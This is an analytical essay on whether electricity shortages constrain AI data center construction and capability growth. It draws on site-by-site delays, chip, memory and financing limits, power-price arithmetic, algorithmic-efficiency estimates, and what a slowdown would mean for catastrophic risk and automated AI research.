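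The missing chillers suggest that the site was unfinished in January, whether or not it had power. But the images don't rule out late power as the cause of the delay, because a builder who expects power to come late has no reason to hurry with the chillers.

Power may be a tighter limit on the site's expansion. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the site has relied on dozens of temporary gas turbines. Around December 1, the Tennessee Valley Authority connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Musk said this would provide almost a gigawatt more, but the utility did not confirm that figure. Skidmore (2026) writes in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* that it is unclear how much of the computing capacity in Memphis is running and how much is installed but has no electricity.

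Musk's plans would make a power shortage at Colossus 2 more likely. He expects the site to have about 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by the end of the year, according to ServerNews. At 370,000 chips per gigawatt, they would need 3.2 GW. The permanent gas plant and the grid connection would together supply about 2.2 GW, and the company has reportedly agreed to remove 69 turbines over the next year. If the chips arrive on schedule, many could sit idle for lack of electricity, though Musk's claim in January is good reason to doubt the schedule.

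The Abilene site fell three to four months behind schedule. On April 17, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the site at 0.6 GW, with four of its eight buildings running. Five days later, Epoch AI's *Changelog* cut this to about 0.3 GW, because a post by Oracle implied that only two buildings were running. Epoch AI also moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November. Oracle had delivered six buildings by September 10, but six would need about 0.87 GW, so the site passed 1 GW only when the last two opened.

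Epoch AI gives no cause for the delay at Abilene. The site's own turbines can supply 360 MW, enough for two buildings but not four, so the delay may have been due to a wait for grid power. However, the site was already taking some power from the grid in April, and late chips or cooling equipment could also explain the delay.

Two sites are still below 1 GW, partly because Epoch AI changed its estimates. In April it stopped counting several buildings at Prometheus after learning that they were not used for AI, which cut the planned total by about 200,000 H100-equivalents. If those buildings were still counted, the site would probably be just above 1 GW today. Prometheus is also behind schedule. In June Epoch AI projected a million H100-equivalents by October, but the site had 770,000 in late November.

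Fairwater Atlanta, which Epoch AI first listed as Fayetteville, after the town, may be smaller than expected. The June data show no expansion beyond about 740,000 H100-equivalents, and the site now has 769,000, so it may be complete at less than 1 GW. Its true capacity could also be above 1 GW, since Epoch AI's estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4.

The three sites that passed 1 GW did so up to about four months late, and nobody has published evidence that a lack of electricity caused the delay at any of them. The test is evidence against multi-year delays at sites already under construction, but it gives little information about how much of the delay was due to power.

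### How long gigawatt sites take to build

When it made the forecast, Epoch AI estimated that sites would take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW. These figures were largely projections, since none of the sites had reached 1 GW yet. The shortest was xAI's plan to build Colossus 2 in 12 months, which ended up taking 13 to 16. Abilene took about two and a half years, from the second quarter of 2024 to November 2026.

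Both times are shorter than the longest waits for a grid connection, but they don't capture all the delay that power can cause. They are measured from the start of land clearing or construction, and a developer may have spent years before that looking for a site with power. They also exclude projects that never started for lack of electricity.

The method can also count a fully equipped building as operating when it has no electricity, unless the owner says otherwise. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if satellite images show that cooling or power equipment is missing. It made roughly this mistake at Abilene, where it thought four buildings were operating until Oracle's post.

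### Chips and memory

The best-known statement that power is scarcer than chips came from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In late 2025 he said that his problem was not the supply of chips, and that he had chips he could not plug in, though he did not say how many. He lacked finished buildings close to power, and either slow construction or a slow utility can cause that shortage. Microsoft has since added a good deal of capacity. Fairwater Atlanta alone has grown from 321 MW of IT power in February to 636 MW.

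By the spring of 2026, people were complaining about a shortage of computing in general. Anthropic's heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes, and OpenAI began to close its video service Sora while demand for its coding assistant surged. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, a researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, named gas turbines as a bottleneck but also said that there was not enough memory. Memory makers wanted to expand but lacked clean rooms, and the few companies able to build memory factories were fully booked. He expected memory prices to rise enough to make smartphones more expensive.

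Rising memory prices are hard to explain if power is the only shortage. A buyer with no electricity for more chips would not bid up the price of the memory that goes into them, except to stock up for later. Orders for processors also suggest that power is not the only shortage. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and customers were still asking for more.

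Heim's explanation for the chip shortage resembles the one for turbines. Chip factories are so expensive that TSMC can't afford to leave much capacity idle, so it won't build for demand that may not appear. Chip and turbine makers both expand more slowly than AI companies would like, and an AI company that expects a delay in one supply has little reason to rush its orders for the other. Over time this tends to make chips and power scarce together, though which is scarcer varies by company and by month.

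Some of the shortage comes from cautious ordering. Heim pointed out that a company like Anthropic can't forecast demand well and loses huge sums if it builds more than it needs. A developer that ordered too little a year earlier will be short of computing even if chips and power were both available when it ordered.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. The capacity estimate is based on the number of Nvidia chips sold and assumes all of them are running, so it can't show whether a lack of power is keeping some idle. The estimates also don't show a general shortage of computing capacity yet. For short requests, Nvidia's newest chips could produce up to 20 billion tokens a second, compared with an estimated demand of 0.2 to 4 billion. For very long requests,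 which AI agents often make, capacity falls to 0.5 billion.

### Money

Anthropic's data center program is a test of whether money is the scarcest input, because the company announced $50 billion of investment in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program. About $34.5 billion of it is for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, and $15.2 billion is for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power.

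In the chip deal, a separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75 percent on $24 billion of that debt. They charge 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't support, partly because those lenders are also the last to be repaid. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year, which is only about 2 percent of the price of the chips.

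Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. The same deals suggest that powered sites were harder to find than money. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack used several developers because each already controlled a site with a power connection, permits and equipment, and having one company develop every site would have taken longer.

This is one company's experience, and it depended on suppliers with strong credit. The Information reports the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck, after a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. All three rent out computing capacity and are much smaller than Google or Amazon, so they may well find it harder to raise money than the largest developers.

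The largest companies are also close to spending more than their current income can cover. In June Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or slow their spending. The Information cites a forecast of 156 GW of data centers by 2030, which could cost nearly $7 trillion. At that scale, money could become the binding constraint even if it has not been so far.

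### What a tripled power price would do

Epoch AI argues that high power prices won't stop the growth of AI, because chips in a frontier data center cost roughly ten times as much as power. The effect of a higher price on the total is

increase in total cost = (price multiple − 1) × power's share of the cost

If chips cost 10 and power costs 1, power makes up one-eleventh of the total, or 9 percent. Tripling the price of power would add 2 to the total of 11, an increase of 18 percent. To double the total, the price of power would have to rise to 12 times its original level.

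Including the cost of buildings slightly reduces the effect of power prices. A gigawatt of IT power requires about $30 billion of computing hardware and $14 billion of other construction, according to Epoch AI. If the hardware lasts four years and the rest lasts fifteen, power falls to 8 percent of the total cost, and tripling its price raises that total by 16 percent.

A developer with a fixed budget could then buy about 15 percent less computing. At the historical growth rate of training compute, that would set the developer back about six weeks. The extra cost is also small compared with a site's income. For each megawatt, an increase in the electricity price from 10 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour would add $1.75 million a year to costs, while AI cloud companies earn an estimated $10 million to $12 million a year.

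The argument weakens if power takes a larger share of the cost. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the infrastructure to power a training run to cost about 40 percent as much as the chips by 2030. At that ratio, tripling the cost of power would raise the combined cost of chips and power by 57 percent. Power has since cost less than that relative to chips. An off-grid power plant for a gigawatt of IT power costs about $5 billion excluding fuel, or 17 percent of the price of the computing hardware.

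### Whether money can buy earlier power

A developer that can afford three times the price for power still can't get it if nobody can deliver it. A company that buys another buyer's place in the turbine queue gets its turbine sooner, but the other buyer gets one later and the total number of turbines doesn't change. A Texas project could not have paid for an exemption from the state's pause on grid connections.

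Buyers willing to pay higher prices can still get power from sources that few would use at ordinary prices, such as small engines and fuel cells. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of on-site generators on order, which suggests that AI companies are paying for such alternatives on a large scale.

For these reasons, Epoch AI expects power shortages to add "months — but not years" to construction times. The delays at New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene fit that forecast, even if power caused all of them. But their developers arranged power before the longest turbine backlogs built up. A company that starts looking for several gigawatts today may wait longer, particularly if it insists on large turbines or a full grid connection.

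Once the chips have arrived, each month of delay at a gigawatt site wastes about $480 million of chip time, so a four-month delay costs $1.9 billion. That is slightly more than the extra cost of paying triple the usual price for electricity for a year.

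## Whether a power limit would stop or slow capability growth

If developers could get no more electricity for their largest training runs at any price, their models would still improve. Chips would keep becoming more efficient, runs could last somewhat longer, and researchers would keep finding better methods, so effective compute would still grow, though more slowly.

### Three scenarios for power

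The remaining growth depends on four factors:

growth in effective compute = growth in power × growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length × growth in algorithmic efficiency

The scenarios below assume that each year chips become 1.4 times as efficient, algorithmic efficiency triples, and training runs lengthen by 15 percent, the middle of the range Epoch AI expects. The historical row uses the past growth in training compute, about 4.5 times a year, and the same tripling of algorithmic efficiency.

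Capability has tended to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute grows by a given factor, so the table compares the logarithms of the growth rates. The last column uses a conversion from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that a 2.7-fold increase in compute adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score combining results from many AI tests.

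| Power per run | Growth in training compute per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Pace compared with the past | Index points per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Historical trend | 4.5 | 13.5 | 100% | 17 |
| Grows 2.2 times a year | 3.5 | 10.6 | 91% | 15 |
| Grows 1.3 times a year | 2.1 | 6.3 | 71% | 12 |
| Frozen | 1.6 | 4.8 | 61% | 10 |

If power were frozen, effective compute would still grow nearly fivefold a year, at about 60 percent of its former pace. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. A gain of that size would take about 19 months with frozen power, instead of 11 months on the historical trend.

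Even if power keeps growing 2.2 times a year, compute falls short of the historical trend because training runs can't keep getting longer as fast as they did. The middle scenario is close to current construction plans for a single site. Microsoft's Fairwater campus should need about 2.7 GW in the second quarter of 2028, and Colossus 2 already has about 1.7 GW, so the power of the largest site would grow 1.36 times a year. New projects or linked sites would raise that rate. A complete freeze in power is a worst case rather than a forecast, since companies are already building larger sites.

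The table assumes that utilization and PUE stay constant and the developer fills its site with the newest chips every year, which would be very expensive. If its installed chips improved by only 26 percent a year, effective compute would grow 4.3 times a year with power held fixed. Run length may also stop growing. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and the trend would reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer as well, growth would fall to 3.8 times a year, about half the former pace.

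### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the largest factor in the frozen scenario and the hardest to measure. Researchers usually compare models from different years and attribute to better methods any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, restates that result: the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year.

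Other estimates range widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives 3.5-fold a year when it includes the training that follows pre-training, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.9 to 37. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) can account for about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023.

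At the tenfold rate, effective compute would grow 16 times a year if power were frozen, or 73 percent of its pace if training compute also kept to its historical trend. At the 2.1-fold rate, it would grow 3.4 times a year, or 54 percent of the corresponding pace. The uncertainty about the rate therefore changes the result less than one might expect, as long as a power limit does not affect algorithmic progress.

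### Better methods may need more compute

Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that it would. They set out to explain the 2024 estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. First they took a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed each time. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9.

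When both designs were trained at several sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023, the gap is about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, adds a factor of 3.7. By this reconstruction, methods improved 3,360-fold in total, and these two size-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For very small training runs, the gain was only about 20-fold.

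Part of what looks like algorithmic progress is therefore a benefit of larger training runs. The Transformer's basic design stayed the same between 2017 and 2023, but its lead over the LSTM kept widening because developers kept training bigger models. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which today's methods stay the same while training compute keeps growing. Algorithmic efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, but it does not improve at all after an initial doubling when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

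A developer with frozen power would lose this part of the gain. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate from the same research that algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for frontier ones. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year after a freeze, effective compute would grow 2.4-fold a year, about a third of the historical pace in the table. That is probably too pessimistic, because the lower rate describes runs that were always small, while a developer held at a gigawatt would still get the full large-scale benefit of any new method it discovered.

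The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 350-fold figure depends on extrapolating to runs that used far more compute. Small errors in the estimate of how the LSTM scales would change that figure greatly. The study stops at 2023, leaves out reinforcement learning, and tests no changes in training data.

Cunningham and colleagues offer two readings of the result. Algorithms and compute may be strict complements, in which case better methods don't help until a developer has the compute to use them, and freezing compute eventually freezes capability. Or researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work with a fixed amount of it. Nobody has observed a long freeze in frontier compute, so the evidence can't yet show which reading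 is right.

A power limit could also make new methods harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that looks unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment can still be valuable at scale. A developer without spare power for large experiments might never discover that value.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues calculate how a slowdown would affect a model's time horizon, a direct measure of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time.

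Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves only through experiments that use compute. Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. From this they derive a simple rule:

future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in compute)

The growth rates are again logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

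As a check, they compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family use the same methods but different amounts of compute. In both families, doubling the compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37 percent. The relationship held over roughly four orders of magnitude but seemed to flatten for the largest models.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. A model with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-month task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent chance, the delay would be seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because less of the growth they require happens before the slowdown begins. If the flattening is real, even one-week tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

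The projection is about money, but the rule can also be applied to a power limit. In the data, OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate as its time horizons, doubling about every seven months. If a company's power were frozen and its chips delivered 40 percent more compute per watt each year, its compute would double only every 25 months, and under this rule its time horizons would double no faster. That is 28 percent of the former pace, close to the pessimistic result above because both make algorithmic progress depend on compute.

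The evidence doesn't fully support the assumption that only compute improves methods. When Whitfill and colleagues include researchers, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by 45 percent instead of 50, so researchers alone make little difference. They assume that AI systems won't speed up research enough to make up for scarce compute. METR takes a milder view in its original study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expecting compute limits to slow growth "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

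Recent history also fits strict proportionality poorly. In January 2026 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, though it later lowered some of the recent values. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling every six months. Something besides compute seems to have lengthened time horizons, so the calendar dates in the forecast are probably too late.

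### Lead times and the slowdown after 2028

Two well-known forecasts of slower scaling attribute little of the slowdown to power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a September 2025 essay, argues that larger projects take longer to pay off. A company could rent enough chips for a $30 million project almost at once. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build, and a very large data center with its own power plant takes two to three. A $300 billion investment might require new chip factories, which take four to five years.

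The essay estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between the decision to invest and the finished model. Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. If that kept growing at its past rate, the company would reach a cluster worth $1 trillion in about 2030. With the longer lead times, it would get there about five years later.

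Power plants account for little of this delay. Even if electricity were available everywhere tomorrow, a very large data center would still take up to three years to build. Expanding a chip factory would take two years, and building a new factory would take longer. Investors would also be just as cautious.

So far the slowdown has not appeared in the largest developers' spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some lead times have also turned out shorter than the essay's estimates. Its date for Meta's Hyperion site was late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's latest data put 1.6 GW there in 2028. This is weak evidence against the essay's argument, because the argument applies mostly to larger sums than anyone has yet spent.

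Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) forecasts that limits on spending will slow the growth of training compute. The compute of the largest training systems grew 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, partly because developers' spending on them grew 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. The 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat.

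Chip performance per dollar and per watt have improved at about the same rate, so compute would still grow roughly 1.4-fold a year if either spending or power were frozen. The two slowdowns would not add together, because a developer that can't afford more chips doesn't need more power. If investors pull back around 2029, a power limit in the same years would slow AI progress very little further.

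One commenter on Nesov's post thinks he overstates the slowdown. Even if spending stayed flat, compute might grow 1.56-fold a year, because chip makers would have to accept lower profits and factories would keep adding capacity. Another thinks that if compute scaling slowed sharply by 2029, the effect on models might not be obvious until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to make full use of the clusters they already have.

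### Getting more training from the same power

A developer with a fixed power supply could give training a larger share of it. If training now gets about a third, as it does across the industry, switching off the service to users would double the power for training, but the company would lose its revenue. At the past growth rate of 2.2 times a year, the doubling would make up for about ten and a half months without new power.

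More efficient inference could make a smaller shift of chips from inference to training less disruptive. Epoch AI finds in its November 2026 data that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute handled about 1.8 times as much work. At that rate, a company whose usage stayed constant could free nearly half its inference chips for training within a year, but usage has been growing much faster than efficiency.

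A company could also free up power for a training run by pausing its experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Moving all the rest into one run would make it ten times as large, an increase that would take almost three years at the past rate of growth in power. The company could do this only for a short time, perhaps to overtake a competitor, because it would have no experiments from which to learn better methods.

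A developer could also use power that now goes to other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If its share rose to half, it would have three to five times as much compute without any new power plants. That increase would otherwise take one and a half to two years of growth in power.

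OpenAI would have to outbid everyone else for compute. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than twice what Colossus 1 is thought to have cost to build. The rental price of GPUs rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. Smaller developers, researchers and companies that use AI for other purposes would lose access first.

This reserve will not last long if the leading companies keep growing faster than the industry. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, so they have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI does not expect a "wall" at that point, because companies can still train new models with a constant amount of compute.

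Reinforcement learning, which can use power scattered across many sites, has worked well. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from conventional to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, or about 18 months of growth on the historical trend. However, reasoning models need more compute for every answer, so a company that saves power in training uses some of it for inference.

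Nesov doubts that reinforcement learning can replace larger training runs for long. He describes experiments in which a model trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original when each had only a few attempts at a problem. The original overtook it when both had more attempts, somewhere between 8 and 400 depending on the test. This suggests that the training made models more reliable at things they could already sometimes do, without teaching them much that was new. Those experiments used only a few hundred training steps. Developers have since had much more practice, but Cunningham and colleagues note that developers have published little on how the benefits of reinforcement learning grow with compute.

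### AI systems that improve AI

AI systems that do AI research could offset a power limit more than any of these measures. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would speed up by itself even if the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stayed constant. In their model this requires

return to research × extra research per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

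The first term is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort, which is about 1 because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. The last term is the 6.5 points used in the scenario table. Each additional point on the index would therefore have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. A fourfold gain spread over the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 9 percent per point. At that level, AI assistance speeds up research but can't on its own sustain faster growth. The estimate is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising.

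Automated research also uses power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Testing the agents' ideas takes compute too. A central question in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If the most important improvements show their value only at scale, thousands of automated researchers would have to wait for the same scarce clusters to test their ideas.

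AI systems could help design more efficient chips too. If they doubled the pace of improvement, efficiency would grow 1.96-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, and effective compute with frozen power would grow 6.8-fold a year, or 73 percent of the historical pace. These gains would arrive only as fast as developers replaced their chips.

### What a slowdown would mean for catastrophic risk

Many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI depend on how quickly capabilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid gains would leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place, and that laws and regulators could fall behind. A power limit would help with both problems by giving researchers longer to study each generation of models before the next arrived, and governments longer to write rules and train inspectors.

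The extra time depends on how much more effective compute the dangerous capability needs. The table shows how long it would take to reach a given increase. The last column assumes that algorithmic progress also drops to 1.5-fold a year.

| Increase needed | Historical trend (years) | Frozen power (years) | Frozen power and slower algorithms (years) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100-fold | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
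| 10,000-fold | 3.5 | 5.8 | 10.4 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 5.3 | 8.8 | 15.7 |

If a dangerous capability threshold is close, even a complete freeze on power growth would delay models from reaching it by only about a year, unless algorithmic progress also slows. If power grew by a factor of 1.3 each year, the delay would be nine months. A power limit would remove the danger only if capability growth stopped altogether before models reached the threshold, which would require chips and methods to stop improving too.

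Existing capabilities would also spread to more organizations even if a power limit froze the frontier. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and chips become 40 percent more efficient, a model that takes 1 GW to train today would take about 13 MW in three years. Many more organizations could then train such a model, and a smaller share of them would be under close supervision. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest slower progress for small developers. If methods became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, the same model would need about 110 MW in three years, close to what a very large training run used in 2025.

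A power shortage could pose more risk when it ends than when it starts. If methods improved for several years while power stayed scarce, developers could apply all those improvements at once when new plants opened. The resulting jump in capability would be largest if the improvements worked best at large scale. A government that relied on scarce power to limit AI would then have little time to react.

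Slower growth in compute could also slow safety research, because safety researchers need chips to study large models. A company short of power has to choose between running these studies, training its next model and serving customers. Whether a slowdown reduces risk therefore depends partly on how much computing companies reserve for safety work.

### The view that current methods need more scale than power allows

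Some people expect a power limit to matter far more than the scenario table suggests, because they think current methods are a long way from the capabilities that would make AI dangerous. In their view, each further advance in language models needs enormous increases in compute and data, and no plausible number of power plants could run that much compute. A power limit would then keep AI below the dangerous level until somebody found a different approach.

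Nesov thinks the next steps could take "possibly decades" if models trained at the scale of about 2030 fall short of the crucial thresholds and reinforcement learning doesn't close the gap. He also estimates that an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^28 operations would need about 1,400 trillion tokens of text, which developers could reach only by repeating the same text many times. More electricity would not solve that problem, though developers could train on video or on text written by other models.

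Gundlach and colleagues give the view some support. They write that if most algorithmic gains need growing compute, limits on energy or chips could slow algorithmic progress substantially, and the growth in AI capabilities may be "more brittle than commonly assumed". They describe how progress depends on compute, but do not estimate how much compute any dangerous capability needs.

AI systems may be close to automating AI research, a capability that matters a great deal to risk. In a 2025 study, METR expected them to automate a substantial part of this research once their time horizons reached tens of hours. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to optimize AI code, though the models still fail at much complex debugging. When Anthropic compared its Mythos Preview model with its researchers on decisions about what to do next in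 a project, the model made the better choice 64 percent of the time. Benchmarks like these may exaggerate what the models can do in real research. If they don't, a power limit that begins near the end of the decade could come too late to delay automated research by much.
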